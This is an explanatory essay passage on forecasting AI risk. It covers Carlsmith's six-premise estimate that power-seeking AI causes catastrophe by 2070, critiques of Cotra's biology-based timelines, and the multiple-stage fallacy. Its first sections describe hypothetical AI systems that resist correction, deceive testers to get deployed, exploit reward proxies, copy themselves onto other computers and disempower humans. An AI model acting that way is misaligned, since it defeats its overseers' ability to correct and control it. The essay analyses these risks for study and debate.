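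*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different objectives give an agent reason to want the same means. Following Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, Carlsmith listed these means as survival, protection of the agent's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Unlike a plane crash, which does its damage and stops, a capable system with a bad objective would have reasons to resist the people trying to repair the damage.

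Carlsmith's experimental example was a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. The researchers rewarded one team of AI agents for staying out of sight and the other for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade a room with movable blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp before the seekers could. The researchers hadn't rewarded either team for controlling blocks or ramps. This shows that training can produce resource-gathering as a by-product. But the environment was very simple, and Carlsmith wasn't sure that the agents were planning in his sense.

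One objection to instrumental convergence is that most people plan and understand the world but are not especially power-hungry. Carlsmith answered that gaining power usually takes them too much effort. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He took more seriously the possibility that training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, even when doing so would serve a faulty objective. He thought this would be delicate to achieve, since the system would have to ignore options that it could tell were useful from its own model of the world. He also said that instrumental convergence was one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. The report has no separate premise for it, so a reader who doubts it has to lower the credences for the premises about alignment and harm.

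### The six premises

Carlsmith put a 65% probability on the premise that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. He spent little time on this premise and relied mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's other reports, including Cotra's. Her model gave a probability above 65% for transformative AI by 2070. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2038. In 2017, AI experts gave a probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. But they gave only 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year, and Carlsmith put little weight on such inconsistent answers.

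Carlsmith gave an 80% probability to there being strong incentives to build systems that can plan and have a broad understanding of the world. Running a company or a series of experiments seems to require both abilities, so people will want machines that have them. Even if they don't, planning systems may be the cheapest to train, or sufficiently sophisticated systems may develop planning without anyone intending it. Carlsmith counted these cases as incentives too, just as people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if the cheapest wood is flammable. He left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised tools would do the work instead. He noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, operate with little understanding of their surroundings.

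The report assigns a 40% probability to the premise that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. A system counts as "safe" if it does not seek power in misaligned ways in any situation it actually meets, even if it might do so in situations that never arise.

Carlsmith saw two main obstacles to giving a system the right objectives. First, designers often have to reward a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. When researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, it drove in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, a system trained on a perfect measure of success may still learn the wrong objective. For example, an AI trained to leave mazes whose exits all have a green arrow may learn to look for green arrows, and would then go to the wrong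 place in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

Carlsmith still thought this premise more likely false than true. Designers can limit a system's abilities and surroundings as well as shape its objectives, and they may have decades to improve their methods. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem, and ordinary testing should expose many failures before release. A deceptive system could pass the tests, but it would have to care enough about the future to want to be deployed, and its deception would have to go unnoticed. He did not know how common such deception would be.

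**Systems in use seek power in misaligned ways that together cause over $1 trillion in damage: 65%.** For scale, he cited costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. He expected that if unsafe systems were tempting to use and safe ones were hard to make, somebody would use the unsafe ones. He compared them to chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than people, which would design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Scientists might keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory at first, but a pandemic would create enormous pressure to use them more widely, and anyone who refused would lose elections to rivals who used them.

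The remaining 35% reflects the strong reasons companies and governments have to avoid such a serious mistake. He also expected *warning shots*, which are smaller, recoverable failures that give people a chance to respond. This premise is true only if they respond inadequately.

Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. Many competing AI systems could be involved, and he did not assume that one suddenly leaps ahead. Such systems might steal money, copy themselves onto other computers or pay people to work for them. But chip factories cost billions of dollars, laboratory science takes time, and the people defending against these systems would have AI too. Serious accidents have sometimes led to drastic responses, as when several countries cut back on nuclear power. Yet governments have still not solved climate change, although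 scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. The other 5% covers the possibility that the AI systems would make something good of the future anyway. He said he hadn't thought much about this number.

### Multiplying the credences

Each credence assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probability that all six are true is their product.

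| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Nearly all humans lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result depends less on the timing premise than on two of the others. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, the product would rise only to 7.9%. It would rise to 12.8% if it were certain either that safety is difficult or that damage would spread to disempowerment. An error in Cotra's dates therefore can't make Carlsmith's figure several times too low through the first premise alone. It could have a larger effect through the other premises, because he counted on decades of safety research and an early arrival of APS systems would leave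 less time for it.

The conditions become more demanding further down the table. To judge the fifth premise, an estimator has to imagine that APS systems exist, that people badly want them, that safe ones are much harder to make, and that unsafe ones have already caused more than $1 trillion in damage. That damage is also evidence that the people in charge are careless, because carelessness makes it more likely.

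Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to be careful or careless. (These numbers are invented.) The damage occurs with probability 40% if they are careful and 90% if they are careless, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. Once it has occurred, it grows into a complete loss of human power with probability 10% in the careful case and 50% in the careless one. Someone who still thinks the two cases equally likely will say 30%. But the damage has made carelessness more likely, and the correct figure is

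(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.65 ≈ 38%.

With 30% for the fifth premise, Carlsmith's product would be 3.9% instead of 5.1%. His explanation suggests that he did try to imagine the later situation. He wrote that things would be "looking dire" by then, although the world might still respond effectively. A disaster of that size could also frighten people into acting, which gives some reason for hope.

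### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith described the product as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe doesn't require all six premises. For example, a dangerous system might escape before anyone decides to use it, somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, or an AI that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for these cases, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". But if he set his credences too high, the true figure could be lower than 5%. He left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI to seize power.

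When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end credences, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The range is wide because multiplying six credences turns moderate differences in each into a large difference in the result. Six credences of 61% give about 5%, while six of 46% give about 1% and six of 86% give about 40%. Someone who thinks each of Carlsmith's credences is only somewhat too low can therefore arrive at a risk eight times his.

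His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He still thought numbers more useful than a phrase such as "significant risk". In setting his credences he tried, but only "hazily", to allow for the fact that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. If he did so by slightly lowering his credence in each premise, the reductions compound, and lowering all six credences by a twentieth lowers the product by about a quarter.

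### The same argument in other forms

Carlsmith included a three-premise version of the argument in an appendix to check whether the argument's form had affected his answer. The premises are that APS systems become feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and that unsafe systems in use disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is about 4.6%.

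His credence that safety would be difficult fell from 40% to 35% because this version does not assume strong incentives. The two figures are consistent if he would have given about 15% without such incentives. The overall probabilities are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six original premises are true, the three shorter ones are too, so the shorter version should be at least as probable, but it comes to 4.6% and the original to 5.1%. The gap is tiny beside his other uncertainties, but if extra premises had been lowering his estimate, the shorter version should have come out higher.

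He also reworded both versions to ask how humanity avoids catastrophe. The three-premise version becomes a list of three ways to avoid it, with probabilities of 35%, 65% and 80%, each conditional on the earlier ones failing. The probability that at least one works is about 95%. The six-premise version also gives about 95%, and shows where Carlsmith's optimism comes from.

| Way out | Probability, if the earlier ones fail | Contribution to the total |
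|---|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible by 2070 | 35% | 35.0 points |
| No strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0 points |
| Safety is not much harder | 60% | 31.2 points |
| Damage stays below $1 trillion | 35% | 7.3 points |
| Humans keep some power | 60% | 8.1 points |
| The outcome is not a catastrophe | 5% | 0.3 points |

About 79 of the 95 points come from the first three rows. Human responses to dangerous systems already in use contribute about 15, because they matter only in the roughly one case in five where the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed.

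The agreement between the versions is weak evidence that the form made no difference. Carlsmith chose the probabilities for every version himself, after he had grown used to the six premises, and he deliberately made them consistent. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove any bias.

### Carlsmith's own warning about adding premises

Before giving his credences, Carlsmith described three ways a chain of conditional probabilities can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises lowers the final probability even if the new ones are almost certain. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

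He cited Yudkowsky's essay on the multiple-stage fallacy and Jeff Kaufman's discussion of it, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's version of the second problem, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is that someone who refuses to assign probabilities that sound overconfident can drive the apparent probability of anything towards zero. For example, a person who never goes above 90% can give at most 53% to a conclusion with six premises and 28% to one with twelve. Only one of Carlsmith's credences was above 80%, which may reflect this reluctance or simply what he believed.

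He fully accepted that the conclusion could be true without all the premises, and said the other biases might remain despite the appendix. But he thought using fewer premises was also risky, because someone who estimates the conclusion directly can forget how many things it requires. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He suggested that dividing the argument into even more premises might be valuable for this reason, though he didn't attempt it.

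Carlsmith's draft already contained these warnings when he announced it on 28 April 2021, two days before Bensinger's first comment and months before Soares published his criticisms. In a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective Altruism, after raising his estimate above 10%, Carlsmith said he still had "some concern" that his choice of six premises was lowering the answer.

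## Earlier forecasts based on biology

Fifteen months after Cotra released her draft, Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that people had been trying versions of her method since the 1980s and that it had never worked. The essay is a dialogue in which he debates several earlier forecasters and then Open Philanthropy. He invented most of the speeches, including his opponents', so they are poor evidence of what those opponents thought. He wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's range of abilities, whereas Cotra wrote about transformative AI.

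### The argument in six steps

1. The arrival date depends on how much computation people can afford, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes at each level of knowledge. There are good graphs of the first. There are none of the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the date.
2. The brain shows how much computation one product of evolution uses. Engineers' machines will use computation very differently, so the brain's figure doesn't tell engineers how much they will need.
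3. Anyone who estimates the requirement has to assume a method of building AGI. Nobody yet knows which method will work, so the estimate probably describes a machine that nobody will build.
4. Using several anchors and a wide range of dates doesn't help, because an average of irrelevant numbers is still irrelevant.
5. Earlier forecasters made the same mistake. Each one replaced the previous biological quantity with a better-sounding one and kept the reasoning. Such forecasts also tend to put AGI about thirty years ahead, which suggests that people settle on whatever date sounds reasonable.
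6. People should therefore throw the estimate away. They shouldn't widen its range or use it as a starting point.

The first step says that AGI becomes possible in the first year *t* in which

computation available(t) ≥ computation required(knowledge(t))

Cotra's model makes the same comparison. Yudkowsky's objection is to the right-hand side, the computation required.

He illustrated it with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date without knowing today's minimum. Someone who guessed that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest people have an IQ of 190 would conclude that the world has fifteen years left, but the whole answer would depend on the guess of 200.

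### What the forecasters predicted

The main precedent is a forecast by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations per second to do the work of the retina, the best understood part of the nervous system. He scaled this up to 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to Moravec's forecast, but strong AI did not follow.

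It is doubtful that Moravec predicted this. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano quoted Moravec's estimate from the book that a humanlike computer would need 10^13 operations per second, which a $10 million supercomputer would provide before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec expected the large effects of AI between those dates. Another commenter cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028, although readers disagreed about whether it referred to intelligent machines or only to their hardware. If the commenters are right, the forecast Yudkowsky used as his main example of failure had not failed when he wrote and has not failed since.

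Moravec's later writing fits the commenters' reading better. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he kept his estimate of a billion instructions per second for the retina but counted the brain as 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Yudkowsky replied to one commenter that Moravec may have been repairing an argument in 1998 that had begun to look bad. This is possible, and the later texts can't prove what Moravec meant in 1988.

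If Moravec did expect human-level machines by 2028, he pushed his forecast back by about twenty years in little more than a decade. The tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power explains little of this, because at the thousandfold growth per decade that he expected in the early 1990s, a tenfold increase takes just over three years. Most of the delay must have come from something else. Perhaps he became less optimistic about how quickly people turn fast hardware into intelligence, which Yudkowsky says nobody can graph.

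Moravec also made a forecast that is easier to check. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should allow robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. Moravec (2003) reported that the computers in research robots had gone from about one million to one billion instructions per second, but he rated the best robots as no smarter than the first tiny vertebrates, well short of a reptile. By his own account, robots' abilities had lagged behind their hardware, which is better evidence for Yudkowsky than the disputed date of 2010.

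The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach this speed in 2023. No $1,000 computer did. It would have needed the theoretical speed of more than 150 of the V100 chips that Cotra used for her price estimate. Kurzweil's error was about the price of hardware, so it is little evidence about whether hardware as fast as a brain is enough for AGI.

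Yudkowsky's next precedent is an unnamed person on the internet who, in about 2006, added up the computation done by all brains before modern humans. The person got about 10^43 operations and concluded that AGI wasn't coming any time soon. The calculation closely resembles Cotra's evolution anchor. But Yudkowsky was recalling it from memory and wasn't sure of the exact figure, and the person gave no date that could turn out wrong.

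Yudkowsky also rather reluctantly included himself. In 1999, at nineteen, he wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020. He also had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | One brain, 10^13 operations per second | 2010 according to Yudkowsky, up to 2030 according to his commenters | No strong AI in 2010; the later dates are still ahead |
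| Yudkowsky, 1999 | He doesn't give one | 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | One brain, 2 × 10^16 operations per second | $1,000 computer in 2023 | Wrong about the hardware |
| Unnamed, about 2006 | All brains in evolution, about 10^43 operations | "Not any time soon" | Impossible to score |

Only two of these dates had passed when Yudkowsky wrote that the trick never works. They were his own and one attributed to Moravec, who may never have given it.

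### Thirty years ahead

Yudkowsky credited Charles Platt with the joke that every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report, with its rounded median of 2050, fits this pattern exactly. Yudkowsky suggested that her model had enough adjustable numbers to produce whatever date already seemed plausible.

The earlier forecasts fit this pattern less well. As Alexander pointed out in his 2022 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Moravec's forecast of 2010 and Kurzweil's of 2023 were each only 22 years ahead. In a 1999 article, Moravec looked about fifty years ahead. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years, but he mentioned Platt's joke in the same speech, and Yudkowsky suspects he chose the number as a reference to it. Vinge said more carefully that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived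 before 2005 or after 2030.

The research group AI Impacts had compiled a larger dataset of past AI predictions, which gives a better test. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, drew Platt's line through it, and Alexander thought the line looked pretty good by eye. Karnofsky disagreed. Barnett then fitted a regression, which put the typical forecast for 2020 more than 30 years ahead, but a few very distant dates strongly affected that result. When he removed every prediction of a date after 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. He admitted the cutoff was arbitrary, and removing the latest dates is bound to bring the median closer.

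Alexander concluded that predicted dates have moved about a year later each year since 1960, but not clearly since 1980. So forecasters tend, loosely, to expect AGI in a few decades. This is a reason to be suspicious of any such forecast, including Cotra's, but it doesn't show that she adjusted her inputs to get one.

Alexander gave an example of how easily a forecaster can do so. He imagined a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long. If ships double in length every eighteen years, they reach 350 kilometres in 2052, which is Cotra's median year. Alexander had estimated a doubling time of fifteen years from the ships of the time and rounded it up to eighteen. Without the rounding, ships reach that length in 2020. The rounding is small and defensible,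 but it moves the date by 32 years, and the calculation has nothing to do with how spacecraft work.

Applying Cotra's method to earlier years and checking whether it still gives 2050 could help clear her of this suspicion, since Platt's rule predicts that the date would move with the year of the forecast. In Yudkowsky's essay, a fictional version of Open Philanthropy says that the report tried to show that the date stays the same. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because if computation and algorithms improve at steady rates, the same calculation gives the same date whether it starts in 2010 or in 2020. The more important question is whether someone in 1988 or 2006 would have chosen those inputs without knowing what came later. Moravec, for example, left out the computation needed for training because few AI programs of his time had a separate training stage that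 required much of it.

### Why computation and not electricity

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for the second step is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He says they use computation in completely different ways too, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because people know so little about how a brain uses computation or how a future AGI would.

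Karnofsky replied to the essay within the month, and Astral Codex Ten quotes his answer to this point. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had been improving steadily as it used more power, if machines had seemed insect-like at about an insect's power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met conditions like these. This is a good reason to forecast AI from computation, but a weaker reason to take the target from the brain, because steady improvement with more computation doesn't show how much is enough, and judgments about what counts as insect-like are vague.

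The dispute over whether AI lacks hardware or ideas is older than Cotra's report. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought the computers were hopelessly slow. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), a later exchange on the same question, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if a field lacks knowledge, there is no particular reason for AI's abilities in it to keep pace with computing power. Moravec replied partly by explaining why AI researchers had gone so long without faster machines.

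Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, took Moravec's side in the most popular comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought forecasters should focus mostly on hardware. Many software improvements also come from having more hardware to experiment on. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, asked whether anyone believed that an old chatbot program could compete with GPT-3 if it had enough computation. Mark Xu answered that each method stops improving much beyond a certain amount of computation. Researchers find a new method when they have the hardware to use it, so overall progress can still follow the hardware fairly smoothly. Kosoy wondered why progress should stay smooth across such different methods, and nobody in the thread gave a strong reason.

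Christiano offered some evidence from chess, where a program called Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. With the software of about twenty years later, a competitor could have won that tournament using about a fiftieth of the computation. With the later hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. But no realistic amount of extra hardware would have brought the 1995 software up to the later standard. Hardware therefore looks more important for repeating an old achievement cheaply, but new achievements seem to depend more on software. AGI would be a new achievement, which favours Yudkowsky here.

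### Testing the model on its own past

Cotra's model already allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky argued that this did not account for new methods. If the computation required halves every two or three years, he said, a team using only the methods of 2006 should be able to match any AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. It should also be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much as AlphaGo used. He plainly thought this absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train neural networks with many layers, so they could not have used the extra computation.

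Cotra answered in the comments that she defined a year's requirement differently, as the computation a large team of good researchers would end up buying if they started work that year with unlimited money and took two to five years. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-2's successors a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more.

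Cotra's definition lets the team invent things during the project, so Yudkowsky's example of researchers stuck with old techniques doesn't refute it. But the definition makes the requirement very hard to measure, because nobody can run the experiment. It also covers only a few years of invention, while Cotra's median forecast was three decades away. Her forecast therefore has to use a smooth rate of improvement to represent every new method that appears in between.

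### An upper bound with a gap in it

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim the report doesn't make. Cotra calculated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous neural network, but didn't assume they would build it that way. If they can afford this wasteful method by some year, they will probably have built transformative AI by about then, either with it or with something cheaper. On this reading, the model gives a soft upper bound on the date, so finding better methods wouldn't count against it.

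The most useful way to read the model is to treat its date as a bound, though Cotra treated it as a central estimate.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply. The affordable method gives a bound only if it works, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He guessed that a model with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level people might expect of GPT-4. If so, the year someone can afford to train it has no special importance. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further research. This disagreement is about how neural networks behave at large scale, which old forecasts can't settle.

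In the dialogue, the fictional Open Philanthropy then objects that if the method might not work at all, Yudkowsky can't also claim that its estimate is predictably too high. He admits that there is "some justice to that" and divides his criticism into two claims. The first is that a biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. The second is that, according to his own separate model, Cotra's dates are too late.

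The second claim doesn't follow from the first and needs its own evidence. The first only removes a reason to believe the 2050 date. Similarly, someone who discovers that a clock has stopped has no reason to think it must be earlier than the clock shows.

### Why he thought 2050 was too late

Yudkowsky's main argument for the second claim is that knowledge accumulates. The compute needed to build AGI by the best known method can only fall, because researchers can always go back to an older method. They also have every incentive to look for a better one, and by 2050 they would have had thirty years to find it. He also argued that the brain is far from the most efficient mind possible. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel that a fast chip could sometimes do in sequence with less computation.

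For people who insisted on biology, he suggested treating the computing requirement as moving between two extremes. In 1960, the known route to AGI that needed the least computation might have been to repeat evolution, at 10^43 operations. Modern training methods had already cut this by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should move it closer to the computation of a single brain. He called this "nothing but a clever argument" for people who wouldn't give up their mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out that Cotra's model already works this way, with the lifetime and evolution anchors as its extremes, though he thought the requirement should fall faster than she assumed.

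The argument about knowledge is sound for the true requirement, but Cotra had only an estimate, and estimates can rise. Moravec's calculation omitted training, and by Yudkowsky's count, Cotra's requirement was about ten trillion times the figure for a single brain. If her estimate left out something equally important, the true requirement could fall every year and still exceed her estimate in 2050.

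The history in the essay supports the same conclusion. AI moved from programs that search through possible moves, to statistical methods, to neural networks with long training runs, and this last change greatly increased the computation that researchers used. Alexander noticed a difficulty in Yudkowsky's argument, which used the failure of early dates such as Moravec's to support the claim that the next forecast would be too late. Alexander still considered the argument about new methods one of Yudkowsky's two best, but new methods mostly make the date more uncertain in both directions.

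### What readers took the main point to be

Readers of the essay disagreed about which argument mattered most. Kokotajlo thought Platt's rule mattered a great deal, because if it were false, there would be much less reason to suspect Cotra's inputs. Adam Shimi, another commenter, called the rule the least important topic in the essay. He counted six mentions of Platt in about 20,000 words and noted that the fictional Open Philanthropy treats one as an unfair jab. On his reading, the essay was about how hard it is to learn what turns computation into AGI. Anyone who knew that would nearly know how to build AGI, so good evidence about when it will arrive should appear only shortly before it does.

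Kokotajlo replied that the model can work without its anchors. He entered his own probabilities for the amount of computation needed, with biology as one influence among several. Shimi answered that the hard part is still finding a basis for those probabilities. Shimi seems to be right about what Yudkowsky meant, but someone deciding whether to start a ten-year research programme still needs some probability that AGI will arrive before it ends. With Kokotajlo's version, readers can at least see which part of the estimate is a guess.

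Yudkowsky also criticised the habit of treating Cotra's date as a default. He had recently met someone who was offended that he didn't move his own estimate towards 2050 to the extent that he was uncertain. In the dialogue, a foolish character called Humbali defends this by saying that a more spread-out set of dates is less confident and therefore safer. Yudkowsky answers that a forecast centred 50,000 years from now is even more spread out, yet it gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which is extremely confident. So uncertainty alone is not a reason to move towards 2050 or any other year. He said explicitly that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali.

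### What past failures can show

Until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, whatever its method, and no forecast can be shown to be too late. Yudkowsky could therefore have said "it's never worked" just as truthfully about expert surveys or his own intuition. One commenter made a similar point by asking what Yudkowsky was comparing the method with, and added that biological forecasts seemed to have done fairly well against the alternatives.

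Karnofsky compared Moravec's forecast with common opinion in 1988. He thought most people then would have dismissed human-level AI as nowhere near happening. If it arrives around 2060, as he then expected, or between 2025 and 2040, which was his guess at Yudkowsky's view, a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was much closer than ignoring the subject. This comparison is generous to Moravec, since many people who gave no number would have accepted "some time next century". But it shows that a forecast can miss its date and still be more useful than the common opinion of its time.

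There are also very few cases. Suppose that Moravec, Kurzweil and the unnamed person of 2006 all failed, and that we had no earlier opinion about the method. A standard rule for small samples would then give the next attempt a one in five chance of success. Even that estimate assumes that the three cases were independent and chosen at random, but a critic chose them from memory to illustrate a mistake, and the later forecasters may have known of the earlier attempts.

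Yudkowsky wrote that past failures justify a scepticism that a good enough new argument can overcome, and he relied on steps two and three to show that Cotra had repeated the old error. Shulman's view of hardware influenced Alexander most, along with evidence that human designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's. He gave the report "the coveted honor of 'I do not make an update of literally zero'", but it hardly changed his mind because he already expected AGI around the middle of the century.

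The precedents show that hardware as fast as a brain isn't enough. The supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time, and his robots' computing speed increased a thousandfold, but the abilities he expected didn't follow. A forecaster therefore needs separate evidence of how much computation it takes to produce an ability, in addition to how much it takes to run it. Cotra tried to supply this from measurements of machine learning, which Moravec could not have done in 1988. His failure is thus a reason to examine that part of her report closely, but only weak evidence that it is wrong.

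## What multiplying stages does to a probability

The objection to Carlsmith's method starts from a rule of probability that nobody disputes. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule applied to two claims in the train and ferry example also holds for six. Any error in Carlsmith's probability that all six premises are true must therefore come from the credences he multiplied.

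Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that people who split an outcome into stages tend to underestimate the probability of each stage. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In an extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that a 50% chance at each stage gives Trump about a 2% chance overall. The exact product is one in 64, or about 1.6%.

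By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Arbital's page on the fallacy breaks the market's 75% into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention.

According to Arbital's page, 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. The likelier mistake was to think that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at best an even chance at each of the last two. Raising the combined probability of those two stages from Silver's 25% to 75% raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%. To keep his 2% forecast after that change, Silver would have had to lower the probability of each of the first four stages to about 40%.

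The market price is an imperfect standard, however. In March the bettors knew how comfortably Trump had won and which rivals had dropped out. In August, Silver had to average over every way Trump might pass four stages, including some in which he barely survived. The right figure for the last two stages may therefore have been below 75%, though 25% still looks much too low.

Silver gave a different explanation in May 2016. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reported that Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model. The early figures were "subjective odds" he turned into percentages. He hadn't built a model because the current nomination process began only in 1972 and the data were patchy. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he still thought history made Trump an underdog, but he thought there were too few past cases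 to justify such a low probability.

In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% was too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". With six equal stages, he would have needed about 68% or 73% at each to get those forecasts. Either change from 50% would have looked modest, but making it at all six stages would have multiplied the forecast by six to ten.

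Another detail supports Yudkowsky. Morris reports that in early January, before anyone had voted, Silver put Trump's chances at 12% or 13%. Trump had by then survived the two stages before Iowa, so the August figures implied a chance of 1 in 16, or about 6%. Silver's January estimate was about twice that, though some of the difference may reflect other news, such as polls.

### Arithmetic and habit

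Yudkowsky thought that Silver had probably estimated Trump's chances of collecting delegates the next spring by picturing him as he seemed in August 2015, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten expectations for months. Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky suspected that imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than seeing one does.

People also forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage as Silver described it. Yudkowsky originally wrote, in a passage Kaufman quotes, that this kind of error did not seem critical in Silver's case, though he had often seen it elsewhere.

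Finally, people tend to choose middling probabilities. Yudkowsky thought readers of research on overconfidence were especially prone to this. They have learned that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they hesitate to write 90% even when it is right. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a reason to add stages.

Each part of this diagnosis combines some arithmetic with a claim about how people behave.

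| Problem | What the arithmetic shows | What the critic must add |
|---|---|---|
| Too little updating | If the stages tend to come true together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low an answer | People stay too close to the separate probabilities even when they try to update |
| Other routes | The product leaves out every way of reaching the outcome that skips a stage | People overlook routes that matter |
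| Middling probabilities | Six even chances give 1.6%, whatever the stages are about | People choose numbers near 50% when they have reason to go higher |
| Extra stages | Splitting a stage correctly leaves the product unchanged | People don't raise the numbers enough after splitting it |

Multiplying stages can make the answer too high as well as too low. Suppose that two stages each have a 60% chance on their own, but the first frightens people so much that the second then has only a 40% chance. The chance of both is 24%, but a forecaster who forgets to update the second figure will get 36%. AI accidents might have this effect if they prompt people to act, though Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much people would do in response.

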